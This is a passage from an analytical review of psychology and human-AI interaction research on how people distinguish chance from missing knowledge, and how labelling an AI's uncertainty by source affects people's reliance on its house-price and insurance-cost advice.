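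Løhre and Teigen took the pronoun as a sign of internal or external uncertainty, which brings it close to the distinction between "sure" and "chance". Fox and Ülkümen (2017), in *Comment on Løhre & Teigen (2016)*, replied that the pronoun and the noun do separate jobs. They asked 192 online participants to rate eight sentences that all gave rain an 80% probability. One rating, from 1 to 4, was for how far the sentence reflected objective facts as opposed to the speaker's opinion. The other, also from 1 to 4, was for whether the speaker was thinking about today's signs (singular) or about how often such signs bring rain (distributional). Four of the sentences show the pattern:

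| Sentence | Objective (1–4) | Distributional (1–4) |
|---|---|---|
| I am 80% sure | 2.08 | 2.33 |
| It is 80% sure | 2.89 | 2.32 |
| I'd say there is an 80% chance | 1.81 | 2.47 |
| There is an 80% chance | 3.01 | 2.40 |

Changing "I" to "it" or "there is" raised the objectivity rating by about one point on average and had no reliable effect on the second rating. Changing "sure" or "certain" to "chance" or "probability" raised the second rating by 0.13 points and had no reliable effect on the objectivity rating. Fox and Ülkümen read this as evidence for two independent features of language. They warn that the two effect sizes aren't directly comparable, because the scales measure different things and the second question was harder to understand.

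However, a designer will probably choose between "I am 80% sure" and "There is an 80% chance", since few people say "It is 80% sure". The first two differ by 0.93 points in objectivity but by only 0.07 in the kind of reasoning they suggest. On these figures, users would mostly learn from the wording how impersonal a forecast is, and very little about whether its uncertainty comes from chance or missing knowledge.

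Juanchich, Gourdon-Kanhukamwe and Sirota (2017), in *"I am uncertain" vs "It is uncertain"*, objected that sentences such as "I think there is an 80% probability" express uncertainty twice, so they can't be compared cleanly with "I am 80% certain". Their own phrases all used the word "certain", gave no numbers and differed only in the pronoun. Speakers in their experiments chose "I" more often for high probabilities and for knowable outcomes, which supports a link between the pronoun and the source of uncertainty.

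Listeners judged an expert who said "I" to be more knowledgeable than one who said "it", but judged a lay speaker who said "I" to be less knowledgeable. None of these experiments had a machine as the speaker, but users' reactions to a machine that says "I am uncertain" may also depend on whether they regard it as an expert.

### Knowable events and bolder judgments

Language is indirect evidence that people distinguish the knowable from the random. If they do, the distinction should also affect the probabilities they give. Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen (2017), in *Judgment Extremity and Accuracy Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, predicted that people would give more extreme probabilities, closer to 0 or 100%, for events that seem knowable. For example, if a chess player and a poker player are each somewhat stronger than their opponents, by the same margin, most people would bet more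 confidently on the chess player, because luck matters more in poker.

In one small study, reminding basketball fans that a game was one of several apparently made its result seem more random. Some of the 75 fans estimated the probability that the Chicago Bulls would beat the Detroit Pistons on 21 March, and their average was 72%. The others were first told that the teams would meet on three dates, and their average for the same game was 63%.

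The first full study involved 150 college basketball fans and 28 games from the 2015 national tournament. Officials rank the teams before the tournament, so the fans had the same public measure of each team's strength, but they differed in how predictable they thought basketball was. For each additional point on the rating scale, where higher scores meant more knowable and less random, the probabilities they gave were 3.7 percentage points further from 50%.

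#### The evidence and the power k

To compare different subjects, Tannenbaum and colleagues had to separate the strength of the evidence from what people do with it. Someone may give extreme probabilities about football simply because the teams in question are badly matched. They used *support theory*, a model by Tversky and Koehler in which people weigh the evidence for a hypothesis *A* against the evidence for its alternative *B*. With *s* for the rated strength of each, the judged odds of *A* are

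$$\frac{p(A)}{1-p(A)}=\left(\frac{s(A)}{s(B)}\right)^{k}$$

The power *k* measures how strongly a person responds to a difference in evidence. If one team seems twice as strong as the other, a person with *k* = 1 gives it odds of 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. At *k* = 2 the odds are 4 to 1, or 80%. At *k* = 0 the person ignores the evidence and always answers 50%.

To estimate *k*, the researchers asked participants for both ingredients. Participants gave the stronger option a score of 100 and scaled the other in proportion, so that a team half as strong received 50. They also gave the probability that one would beat the other. Taking logarithms turns the equation into a straight line:

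$$\ln\frac{p(A)}{1-p(A)}=k\,\ln\frac{s(A)}{s(B)}$$

The slope of the line is *k*. In the second study, 205 online participants each answered six questions from a pool of twelve, on subjects including sports, weather, films and geography. A question about a soccer match between Italy and Germany had the lowest knowability rating, 2.4 out of 7. The question of whether the Atlantic is larger than the Indian Ocean had one of the highest, 6.4. People claimed complete certainty in 43% of their answers about the oceans and 2% of their answers about the match. Across the twelve subjects, the average knowability rating correlated with the estimated *k* at 0.88.

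Twelve subjects differ in many ways besides knowability, so the third study kept the subject the same. The 199 participants compared temperatures in pairs of American cities, once for last year's average and once for an arbitrary day last year. They rated the average as more knowable and responded more strongly to the evidence when judging it. Part of this is reasonable, since temperatures vary more from day to day than yearly averages do from year to year. But participants who saw a larger difference in knowability between the two tasks also tended to show a larger difference in *k*, with a modest correlation of 0.24.

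The fourth study tried to change the mindset and leave the question alone. One hundred students first predicted a long series of Xs and Os. Half of them were told to work out the pattern, and the other half to guess what a random generator would produce next. All of them then estimated which of two cities would be warmer on the following 1 July. The values of *k* from the third and fourth studies imply these probabilities when the evidence is 2 to 1:

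| Condition | *k* | Judged probability at 2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Warmer on average last year | 2.17 | 82% |
| Warmer on an arbitrary day last year | 1.53 | 74% |
| Warmer on 1 July, after looking for a pattern | 1.44 | 73% |
| Warmer on 1 July, after guessing at random | 0.97 | 66% |

The last two rows would be the most relevant to AI displays, because only the framing differed, but they are also the weakest evidence. Students who had looked for a pattern rated the temperatures as slightly more knowable than the other students did (4.39 against 4.27), but the difference was not statistically reliable. The exercise may therefore have affected their judgments in some other way, such as by changing their general confidence. The published p-values also match one-sided tests. With the usual two-sided test, the p-value would be about 0.07 for the difference in how extreme the judgments were and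 about 0.04 for the difference in *k*.

### When boldness helps

Extreme probabilities pay off when they are right. Tannenbaum and colleagues scored their participants with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower is better. The score splits into three parts:

$$\text{Brier score}=\text{outcome variance}+\text{calibration error}-\text{resolution}$$

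The outcome variance depends on the events, not the forecaster. *Calibration error* is large if, for example, the things a person calls 80% likely happen only 60% of the time. *Resolution* is high if her forecasts separate the events that tend to happen from the ones that don't. Someone who gives every baseball team a 50% chance of winning its game is well calibrated but has no resolution.

In the three studies that allowed this analysis, people who saw events as more knowable had worse calibration and better resolution. Among the basketball fans, the quarter of answers with the highest knowability ratings had a calibration error of 0.008 and a resolution of 0.070, compared with 0.002 and 0.039 for the lowest quarter. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and knowability ratings had no reliable relationship with the overall score. People who saw events as more knowable were more confident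 in their picks but did not pick the right winner more often.

Whether that helps depends on how often such picks are right. Suppose two people both see 2-to-1 evidence that a house will sell within a month. One has *k* = 1 and says 67%, and the other has *k* = 2 and says 80%. If 90% of such houses sell, their expected Brier scores are 0.14 and 0.10, so the person who says 80% does better. If only 60% sell, the scores are 0.24 and 0.28, so the person who says 67% does better. They break even when about 73% sell, halfway between the two forecasts.

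Across the studies, seeing an event as knowable tended to improve scores on easy questions, which most people got right, and made scores worse on hard ones. Tannenbaum and colleagues suggest that reminders of chance might help forecasters in fields with chronic overconfidence, and that underconfident forecasters might benefit from reminders that the answer is knowable, but they did not test either idea.

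If they are right, a label can affect users in a way that decision theory leaves out. A user who reads "due to chance" may learn something about the AI's estimate of the house price and also become less bold about her own. "Due to missing knowledge" is riskier because "epistemic" has two meanings. The designer means that the system knows little about this house, so its estimate deserves less weight. A user may think it means that the price is knowable and become more confident in whatever evidence she has. She might be justified if she knows the neighbourhood. If she doesn't, the label would have made her bolder when both she and the system know little.

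A person's knowledge of the subject may also change how strong the effect is. In two of their data sets, Tannenbaum and colleagues found signs that seeing an event as knowable raised *k* mostly among people who felt well informed. People who feel ignorant give probabilities near 50% anyway. The researchers call this pattern tentative because its combined p-value was 0.035 and they measured knowledge with a single question.

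### Investors and urns

Perceptions of uncertainty also correlate with financial choices. Ülkümen and colleagues report that a 2016 working paper by Walters and colleagues found that investors who saw the stock market as more knowable diversified less, traded more often and valued financial advice more. The first two habits are consistent with bolder judgment. The link with trading could also have a common cause, since people who enjoy following the market may both trade more and believe they understand it.

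The finding about advice conflicts with the averaging rule, under which a user should rely more on an AI whose uncertainty comes mostly from unforeseeable chance. The investors valued advice less when the market seemed random, which makes sense if they were asking whether an adviser could tell them anything useful. A user who reads "due to chance" might ask the same question and ignore an estimate that is as good as possible.

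People's dislike of unknown odds may also depend on the kind of uncertainty. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 problem, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture. Most people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour they are given. Fox, Goedde-Menke and Tannenbaum (2021), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that this is because people dislike betting on their own ignorance about something knowable. On this view, randomness can make a bet more attractive, because it gives an ignorant person a chance to be lucky.

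They test this with a third bet that isolates the knowable part. Each of the following pays 100 dollars if red wins:

- **Bet A:** draw one ball from an urn with one red and one black ball.
- **Bet B:** draw one ball from an urn with three balls, each of which may be red or black.
- **Bet C:** say whether most of the balls in that second urn are red.

If red and black are equally likely for every ball, the chance of winning is 50% in all three cases, but the source of the uncertainty differs. Bet A is pure chance. Bet C involves no chance, since the majority colour is already fixed and the bettor doesn't know it. Bet B mixes the two. The entropy formula used for AI predictions splits Bet B's 1 bit of uncertainty into about 0.69 bits of chance and 0.31 bits of missing knowledge.

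Someone who only wants the highest expected gain will be indifferent between bets A, B and C. Many standard theories of ambiguity aversion can explain why people prefer A to B, but not why they also prefer B to C. In six preregistered experiments with urns and everyday events, Fox and colleagues found that people who dislike ambiguity preferred bets with a larger share of chance when they felt ignorant. The preference grew as people felt less informed, and was sometimes strong enough that they chose a bet that was worse by any standard. Describing the same bet as more knowable or more random also changed how attractive it was.

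Fox and colleagues explain this preference in terms of credit and blame, since losing through bad luck is less embarrassing than losing through ignorance. The same reasoning predicts that the preference will reverse for people who feel competent, as Heath and Tversky had found in an earlier experiment. Students who knew a lot about football preferred betting on their football predictions to betting on a draw of poker chips with equal odds, but they preferred the chips to their predictions about politics.

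A doctor or a house buyer who acts on an AI's advice may have to justify the decision afterwards, so fear of blame is a realistic motive for avoiding unknown odds. A label that attributes the uncertainty to missing knowledge could make them avoid an option that is just as good as the alternative. But Fox and Tversky (1995) found that the dislike of unknown odds shrank or vanished when separate groups of people each valued one urn, with no comparison to remind them of what they didn't know. A display that puts the label on only some cases may bring that comparison back.

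What people say also conflicts somewhat with what they do. In hypothetical scenarios, people prefer to bet on a die before it is rolled rather than after it has landed out of sight. But Juanchich and colleagues cite work by Robinson and colleagues (2009) in which people facing the choice in real life preferred to guess after the roll.

### One intuition or two

Most of these results would also hold if people had only one intuition, running from "knowable" to "random". Tannenbaum and colleagues analysed their data that way, reversing the scores on the randomness statements and averaging them with the rest into a single index. An event that seems both knowable and random therefore gets the same middling score as one that seems neither. Ülkümen and colleagues likewise subtracted one score from the other in the sentence-completion study. Neither analysis can show that the two notions are separate.

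The best evidence for two intuitions comes from the 154 students who rated everyday events. For most events, students who gave a higher knowability score tended to give a slightly lower randomness score, but the correlation was not statistically significant. Both scores helped to predict whether students chose "sure" or "chance". Comparing events gives less clear evidence, because the published averages for the twenty events have a correlation of about −0.6. Events that seemed more random mostly seemed less knowable, although the temperature next Tuesday was an exception.

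*Modeling the Subjective Perception of Uncertainty* describes an experiment with 185 participants. The researchers varied epistemic uncertainty (from missing knowledge) and aleatory uncertainty (from chance) separately, each at a low and a high level, in written scenarios and in lotteries with real money. Participants' ratings of the two were still strongly correlated, which suggests that people don't perceive them independently. Both ratings were also related to how uncertain participants felt in general. A two-question measure did at least as well as the longer rating scale.

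Participants who learned about the options by trying them out also reported less uncertainty of both kinds. Epistemic uncertainty should fall, because experience with a lottery shows how often it pays, but the lottery itself remains just as random. People may have felt less unsure overall and lowered both ratings.

This doesn't refute Fox and Ülkümen, whose claim is partly about logic. Two properties can be distinct and still occur together, and someone who knows that a thing is knowable in principle still knows little about how much uncertainty remains. People can also tell a coin toss from a trivia question without being able to say how much of each kind of uncertainty a forecast contains. The children with the trays could tell the two kinds apart, but adults in the lottery experiment seem to have had difficulty judging how much of each was present.

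For AI displays, the second task is harder. Users only have to recognise a type of uncertainty when a label names a single source, but they have to keep two quantities apart when a display shows a high level of one type and a low level of the other. People who tend to merge the two may conclude only that the system is "fairly uncertain". Participants in these experiments were not judging machines, but research on a 2026 scale of perceived system predictability suggests that the distinction carries over at least to the extent that both notions appear in the way users talk about systems.

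## The house-price experiments

Holstein and colleagues ran two online experiments in which people estimated American house prices using advice from an AI system, given as an interval. In the first, each participant read that the interval reflected a single source of uncertainty, either "data uncertainty" (aleatoric) or "knowledge uncertainty" (epistemic). In the second, some participants saw only the interval, while others also saw the level of uncertainty from each source.

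Holstein and colleagues considered three ways people might respond. People might treat both sources of uncertainty alike and rely less on the advice as the interval widens. They might rely on the advice less when the uncertainty comes from one source than when it comes from the other, at every width. Or they might treat the two sources alike when the interval is narrow and differently when it is wide. The researchers expected the source to matter but did not predict which one would lower reliance more.

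### Twelve houses and one label

The first experiment had 80 participants, all US residents recruited through Prolific, with 40 randomly assigned to each label. A tutorial explained where their assigned type of uncertainty comes from, how it can be reduced and what it means for the AI's advice. Participants then took a comprehension check. Anyone who answered wrongly got an explanation and a second attempt, and could go on to the task only if they then answered everything correctly.

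The results therefore come from people who had just passed a test on what the label means. Users of an ordinary product would get a line of help text at most, and many would not read it. If a label has little effect on the participants, it is unlikely to have more effect on users who don't know what it means.

Each participant estimated the prices of 12 houses, drawn at random from 120. For each house they saw the number of bedrooms and bathrooms, the living space and the median household income in the area. They gave a first estimate, saw the AI's interval with its label, and could then revise their estimate. Everyone earned $2, and the most accurate 10% earned another $1.30.

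The researchers created the advice themselves, without an AI, by taking the houses from a public dataset and building a price interval for each one. The uncertainty ranged from 3% to 90% in steps of 3 percentage points, where 3% on a 100,000-dollar house means an interval from 97,000 to 103,000 dollars. They then moved the middle of the interval away from the true price, up or down at random, by three quarters of the stated uncertainty. For a 400,000-dollar house with 40% uncertainty, this moves the middle by 120,000 dollars, giving an interval of either 120,000 to 440,000 dollars or 360,000 to 680,000 dollars.

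Holstein and colleagues measured reliance as the weight of advice. They kept decisions with a weight between 0 and 1.2 and dropped the rest as outliers or random answers. They allowed weights slightly above 1 because participants had to judge for themselves where the middle of the interval was.

### Reliance by width and by label

Participants relied less on advice with wider intervals. In the researchers' regression, the weight of advice fell by 0.338 for each 100-percentage-point increase in uncertainty (p < 0.001). This figure applies to people who saw the "data uncertainty" label and whose first estimate lay outside the interval. The slope was 0.170 steeper for the "knowledge uncertainty" label, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

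The published coefficients imply these weights:

| Label | First estimate | 10% uncertainty | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | outside the interval | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Knowledge | outside the interval | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Data | inside the interval | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Knowledge | inside the interval | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

The label itself had a coefficient of −0.003 (p = 0.95), and Holstein and colleagues conclude that participants did not weigh the two sources differently. But the slope in the regression also varies with the label, so this coefficient estimates the difference between labels at zero uncertainty, where there is nothing to label and no effect would be expected. The difference in slope is a better test, and its result is less clear. At the average uncertainty of about 45%, the regression implies a weight about 0.08 lower under the knowledge label for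 people whose first estimate lay outside the interval.

The paper's results section calls the steeper slope a non-significant trend, but its conclusion omits that qualification and says of a single source, "we find a level-dependent differentiation strategy", meaning that people treat the sources differently as uncertainty grows. A p-value of 0.08 is weak evidence both for that claim and for the labels having the same effect.

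The experiment also had no group that saw the intervals without a label, so it can compare the two labels but can't show whether either one changed reliance relative to a plain interval. Each participant saw the same label on all 12 houses and may have come to treat it as a fixed part of the screen. A real system would presumably show "data uncertainty" for some houses and "knowledge uncertainty" for others, which would give users a reason to notice the difference.

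### When the first estimate is already inside the interval

How much participants used the AI's advice depended more on whether their first estimate fell inside its interval than on the label. When it did, the weight of advice was 0.574 lower for the narrowest intervals (p < 0.001) and stayed nearly flat as the interval widened. The researchers call this the confirmation of *prior beliefs*. The flattening was similar for both labels (p = 0.37 for the difference).

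A low weight can reflect trust in the AI as well as distrust. Suppose the AI gives an interval of 300,000 to 500,000 dollars for a house that a participant has already valued at 450,000. She may take the interval as support for her estimate and keep it, which gives her a weight of 0. A participant who ignores the AI because she thinks it is worthless also gets 0. Holstein and colleagues note the same ambiguity, since people whose estimates fall inside the interval may trust it too much as confirmation while making too little use of its midpoint.

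The weight is also unstable when the first estimate is close to the midpoint. If the participant first estimates 395,000 dollars and lowers her estimate by 10,000 on reflection, her weight is −2 and the decision drops out of the analysis. The same revision from a first estimate of 600,000 gives a weight of 0.05.

Wide intervals contain more people's first estimates than narrow ones do, so average reliance would fall with width even if nobody became more sceptical. The regression separates this effect from other effects of width by accounting for whether the first estimate was inside the interval. The simple averages that the second experiment also reports combine these effects.

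### Two levels side by side

The second experiment had another 80 participants, who took a four-part tutorial. The first three parts taught everyone about both sources of uncertainty, and the last part, on how to use the information, differed between the two groups. Each part had a comprehension check, and the researchers again excluded anybody who failed twice. One group then saw only an interval for the combined uncertainty. The other group saw the same interval beside separate levels for data uncertainty and knowledge uncertainty, each "very low", "low", "high" or "very high". Participants could reopen the tutorials during the task.

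Each source of uncertainty had four levels, making 16 combinations, and every participant valued one apartment for each combination. The median participant took 25.5 minutes, compared with 13.5 in the first experiment, which had fewer houses and a shorter tutorial.

The decomposed display made no detectable difference to overall reliance. The average weight of advice was 0.475 for the group with the combined interval and 0.446 for the group with the two levels (p = 0.315). Both groups had learned about the distinction, so this comparison measures the effect of showing the levels, not whether explaining the distinction changes how people read a plain interval.

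Within the group that saw the levels, reliance fell as either source increased. The regression gives these changes from the "very low" level, for first estimates outside the interval:

| Level | Data uncertainty | Knowledge uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Low | −0.134 | −0.033 |
| High | −0.217 | −0.179 |
| Very high | −0.267 | −0.244 |

All of them except the −0.033 are statistically significant. When both sources of uncertainty were very low, the average weight on the advice was 0.88. When both were very high, the average was 0.18 and the median was 0, so at least half of those decisions left the first estimate unchanged. Some of those participants will have rejected the advice, but others must have found that the wide interval already included their estimate.

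Participants whose first estimate fell inside the interval again relied less on the AI, by 0.384 at the lowest uncertainty levels. Very high knowledge uncertainty seemed to reduce their reliance by only about 0.09, compared with 0.24 for participants whose estimate fell outside the interval, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.063). There was no comparable difference for data uncertainty.

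#### Comparing the sources

Holstein and colleagues compared average reliance under data uncertainty and knowledge uncertainty at each of four levels. None of the differences was significant. Reliance was 0.07 lower for knowledge uncertainty at the "very low" level (p = 0.11) and 0.05 higher at the "very high" level (p = 0.25), with almost no difference at the two levels in between. Tests of the slopes were not significant either.

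Because of the experiment's design, this comparison can only detect a difference in how steeply reliance falls. Everyone saw every combination once, so the average over the four data levels and the average over the four knowledge levels both equal the average over all 16 apartments. If reliance is lower for knowledge uncertainty at one level, it must be higher at another. The published differences cancel out, apart from small distortions caused by the excluded decisions. The comparison can't detect a participant who relied less on one source at every level, which was the second of the three patterns the researchers considered.

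The fall is also hard to interpret. Each source of uncertainty added to the interval's width, so an apartment with a higher level of either usually had a wider interval. Participants who looked only at the width would have produced much the same results. Holstein and colleagues interpret the result as a "generic strategy", in which people use both levels in the same way, but people may not have used them at all. A cleaner test would compare reliance on the predictions for two apartments with equally wide intervals, one dominated by data uncertainty and the other by knowledge uncertainty.

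Another difficulty is that "very high" meant the top quarter of that source's own values, not a fixed number of dollars or share of the total. In the simulation, each source contributed half of the total on average, so the cut-offs for the two should be similar. But in a real system where market variation causes much more uncertainty than missing knowledge does, "very high" knowledge uncertainty could be a smaller amount than "low" data uncertainty. The researchers defend relative levels because very high knowledge uncertainty reveals a gap in the training data, however large the data uncertainty is. That is useful for deciding whether to ask somebody else, but it can mislead a user who is deciding how much to rely on the estimate.

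#### Two trends in opposite directions

Reliance fell somewhat faster under the knowledge label in the first experiment, but somewhat faster with data uncertainty in the second. Holstein and colleagues suggest that people see knowledge uncertainty as a judgment of the AI's competence when it appears alone, but as just another component of the uncertainty when data uncertainty is also shown.

This is plausible, but it rests on comparing one non-significant trend with another. The experiments also differed in their tutorials, the number of valuations and how the researchers generated errors, and any of these could have changed the result. *Layers of Uncertainty* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2025) found a stronger effect for aleatoric uncertainty in a third experiment, on health insurance costs, which was the reverse of the trend in the first house-price experiment.

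### Would it have paid to use the labels?

Holstein and colleagues measured how far people followed the advice but not how accurate their final estimates were, which they list as a limitation. But the way they built the advice shows what a participant could have gained by paying attention to the source of the uncertainty.

In the first experiment, participants could not gain anything by using the label. Both groups drew their houses from the same pool, so the middle of the interval was off by three quarters of the stated uncertainty under either label. Participants were right to rely less on wide intervals, which were less accurate. But a house with a "knowledge uncertainty" of 40% came with exactly the same advice as it would have with a "data uncertainty" of 40%, so they had no reason to rely less on the advice because of the knowledge label.

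Participants couldn't know this, so their behaviour still shows how people respond to the words, but not that they misunderstood or misused the labels. If they took the knowledge label at face value, they should have relied less on the AI under that label, according to the formula for averaging two estimates. The non-significant trend went in that direction.

In the second experiment, the source of the uncertainty did matter. To make the simulation more realistic, the researchers trained a neural network on the housing data and looked at where it was uncertain. They ran it 25 times on each house with random parts of the network switched off, and compared the runs to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty was higher for unusual combinations, such as small houses in rich areas and large houses in poor ones, while aleatoric uncertainty was spread more evenly.

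The advice participants saw followed this pattern but was again simulated. Its error had a random part, with a standard deviation of 0.1 (presumably 10% of the price), and a part that grew with the epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty widened the interval but did not make the midpoint less accurate.

Participants therefore had good reason to rely less on the AI as knowledge uncertainty rose, but no comparable reason as data uncertainty rose. Yet they reacted to data uncertainty at least as strongly. Suppose a participant's own estimates are typically off by 30% and the AI's by 10%, and the errors are independent. Her final estimates are most accurate if she gives the AI's estimates a weight of 0.9. With a weight of 0.8, her final estimates are typically off by about 10%. If a very high level of data uncertainty makes her lower the weight to 0.55, the typical error rises to about 15%.

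These figures are invented, and actual losses would depend on how good people's own estimates were. But they suggest that treating the sources alike, which did no harm in the first experiment, probably made people less accurate in the second. The dataset contains the true prices, so the researchers could check this by comparing the errors in the two groups' final estimates.

The experiment seems a somewhat generous test of the labels, because actual prices did not scatter more widely around the estimate when aleatoric uncertainty was high, as they would in a well-calibrated system. An apartment whose interval was wide because of aleatoric uncertainty therefore had a surprisingly accurate midpoint. In a real market, some of that scatter would return, adding error that users could not remove however much weight they gave the AI's estimate. Relying too little on the AI would still be a mistake,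 but it would account for a smaller share of the final error.

The task also excluded the options that make knowing the source of uncertainty most useful. Participants could not ask a local estate agent, wait for more sales data or decline to value a house. They could only move their own estimate closer to the AI's. They also could not see photographs or visit the house to find something the system might have missed. Some may have known more than others about American house prices, but Holstein and colleagues did not measure their expertise.

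### More rejection is not better judgment

The most favourable result for the decomposed display comes from an exploratory analysis, one that tests no hypothesis set in advance. The researchers counted how often people rejected the advice when uncertainty was "high" or "very high". The group that saw separate levels for data and knowledge uncertainty rejected it more often than the group that saw the combined interval. After correction for multiple tests, the p-value was 0.026 for high data uncertainty and 0.053 for high knowledge uncertainty.

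Holstein and colleagues take this to mean that naming the sources "enables participants to more critically evaluate the AI's advice". Critical evaluation would mean rejecting bad advice more often than good advice, but they did not analyze whether the rejected advice was bad. The clearer of the two increases in rejection was for data uncertainty, which did not make the advice less accurate, so at least some of the additional rejections were probably of good estimates.

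The statistical test also assumes independent observations, but each participant made eight decisions at the high and very high levels of a source. If the researchers treated each decision as a separate observation, the p-values are too low.

An experiment on a different kind of decomposed advice shows why it matters whether people reject more advice or judge it better. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compares four displays for a system that combines several types of input and is right 75% of the time. The first showed only the overall advice, the second added advice for each type of input, the third instead added explanations, and the fourth added both. People followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice in 61.8% of decisions with the first display and 66.9% with the fourth.

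The displays changed how often people followed the system but not how well they told right advice from wrong. Because three quarters of the advice was correct, following it more often was enough to raise the score without better judgment. Across all four displays, people overrode about 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the wrong advice. Someone who accepted all the advice would have scored 75%, better than the average with the richest display.

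The house-price result goes in the opposite direction, but it also leaves open whether the display made people more discerning. Rejecting more advice helps people if the advice is mostly worse than their own judgment and harms them if it is mostly better. To show that people had become more discerning, an experimenter would have to find that the share of bad advice they rejected rose by more than the share of good advice they rejected.

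### How large an effect could have gone unnoticed

With 40 people per label, a non-significant result does not rule out effects that a designer would care about. In the first experiment, the estimated difference in slope was −0.170 with a standard error of 0.098, which gives 95% confidence limits of about −0.36 and +0.02. When uncertainty is 90% and the first estimate is outside the interval, the knowledge label might therefore lower the weight of advice by as much as 0.33, or make practically no difference.

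If the true difference in slope equaled the observed one, it would be significant in only about 41% of experiments with 80 participants. Raising that to the usual 80% would take roughly 210 participants, assuming the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Recruiting that many people is not difficult for an online study with 2-dollar payments.

The published figures allow only a rough comparison of the combined and decomposed displays. If the two groups were equal in size and the combined group varied about as much as the decomposed group, the difference of −0.029 in average weight has a standard error of about 0.04. The decomposed display might therefore have changed the average weight by anywhere from −0.11 to +0.05. A very large effect on overall reliance is unlikely, but a moderate one remains plausible.

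The second experiment compares the two sources of uncertainty a little more precisely. At the "very high" level, the published interval for the difference in reliance runs from −0.04 to +0.14, where a positive number means more reliance under knowledge uncertainty. Very high knowledge uncertainty is therefore unlikely to have lowered reliance much more than very high data uncertainty did, at least when people saw both. The simulation gave people reason to rely much less under knowledge uncertainty, so this is the strongest evidence in the two experiments that showing the two sources separately does not by itself lead people to lower their reliance for the right source.

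Averages may also hide opposite reactions that cancel out. One participant might trust the AI more when the market causes a wide interval, while another decides that the AI is useless in a random market. The experiments did not ask people to explain their reasoning or rate their own confidence, because the researchers thought the tutorials and repeated valuations already took a lot of effort.

### The proposed displays

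Holstein and colleagues suggest that designers choose which uncertainty to display based on the task. They would consider showing only epistemic uncertainty where unfamiliar cases are dangerous. In their example, a diagnostic system alerts the doctor that it lacks training data on a rare disease, so that she consults another expert. For house prices, they would show both sources of uncertainty, since buyers also need to know how much the market varies.

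The medical proposal draws on the idea that knowledge uncertainty stands out more when it appears alone, which depends on the trend with p = 0.08. The stronger argument for the proposal is the value of a referral, but neither experiment included that option. A doctor who must choose a treatment today needs the overall probability. If the aleatoric part is hidden, low epistemic uncertainty could make her think the diagnosis is safe when the test results are ambiguous.

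A second proposal is a layered display, in which users would first see a general indication of uncertainty and could then open a more detailed view of its sources. This would keep the first screen simple, and most users would not need the lesson that participants needed in the second experiment. Holstein and colleagues did not test this design. Users would also have to know when to open the detailed view, and the case for a label is strongest when the total uncertainty gives no hint that they should. A designer could address this by showing a warning on the first screen whenever epistemic uncertainty is high.

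More detail can also have unwanted effects. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment that showed people the uncertainty in a language model's answers, either for the whole answer, for relations within it, or for individual tokens (words or fragments of words). The token-level display made people agree with the AI more often without helping them detect errors. The relation-level display led people to click fewer links and search the web less, but not to agree with the AI more often. Some people apparently relied on the uncertainty information instead of checking. None of these displays separated chance from missing knowledge, so the result doesn't apply directly to displays that do, but a detailed second layer about an AI's uncertainty might have the same effect.

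The remaining proposals address people's tendency to stick to their first estimate. A system could highlight the gap between the user's estimate and the AI's, especially when the interval is wide, or ask the user to consider several possible prices before choosing one. It could also let the user change a feature of the house, such as the number of bathrooms, and see how each kind of uncertainty changes.

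Holstein and colleagues also suggest attributing uncertainty to individual features, as existing methods do for predictions. A buyer might learn that the interval is wide mainly because the house is very large for its neighbourhood. This is more specific than "knowledge uncertainty: very high", and she could act on it by comparing the house with large houses elsewhere. But the attribution can cover only the features that the system has, so it would leave out others, such as the view from the kitchen.

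## Experiments on insurance costs and on forecaster confidence

Unlike the first house-price experiment, an experiment on health insurance costs included a baseline display with no uncertainty information. Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026), in *More Than Confidence Scores*, describe a two-stage task in which 240 people predicted insurance costs with an AI's help. Showing either kind of uncertainty significantly lowered reliance on the AI compared with the baseline, and showing aleatoric uncertainty lowered it more. Showing either kind also made people modestly more satisfied with the system and more inclined to call it useful.

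A 2025 abstract by Asrzad and colleagues describes the same task, the same two stages and the same number of participants. It almost certainly reports the same experiment, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

Only the earlier abstract reports that high uncertainty of either kind lowered trust, while low uncertainty raised it above the level for AI predictions alone. The two accounts are compatible if the drop at high levels outweighed the rise at low ones, or if "trust" and "reliance" refer to different measures. A designer would want to know which explanation is right, because a useful display makes people rely more on the AI's best predictions and less on its worst. A display that only lowers reliance might just be making people wary.

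The abstracts give the directions of the effects but not their sizes. Neither one quotes the wording that participants saw or mentions whether their predictions became more accurate. Neither mentions a direct test of the difference between the two kinds of uncertainty, and two effects can both be significant against a baseline without differing significantly from each other. If half of the participants saw each kind, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations, which is fairly small. With three groups of 80, the difference would have to be about 0.44 standard deviations for the same chance of detection.

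Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2024), in *Navigating Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in AI-Driven Decisions*, originally also proposed to study how people with different levels of machine learning expertise handle the two kinds of uncertainty. The project's later abstracts report no such comparison, so it is unclear whether experts would react to chance in the same way.

### Why chance might put people off more

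According to the averaging rule, a user who can't foresee the chance part either should not rely less on the AI because of it. The insurance result therefore looks like a mistake by participants, but it may have occurred because the aleatoric intervals were wider. Medical costs vary widely even among people of the same age and habits, since most have an inexpensive year and a few end up in hospital. Suppose the aleatoric part of a prediction has a standard deviation of 4,000 dollars and the epistemic part 1,000. If each display showed its own part at its real size, the aleatoric interval would be four times as wide, and people who reacted only to width would produce the published result.

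In the first house-price experiment, where both labels came with the same range of widths, the trend went the other way but was not significant. This slightly supports width as the explanation for the insurance result.

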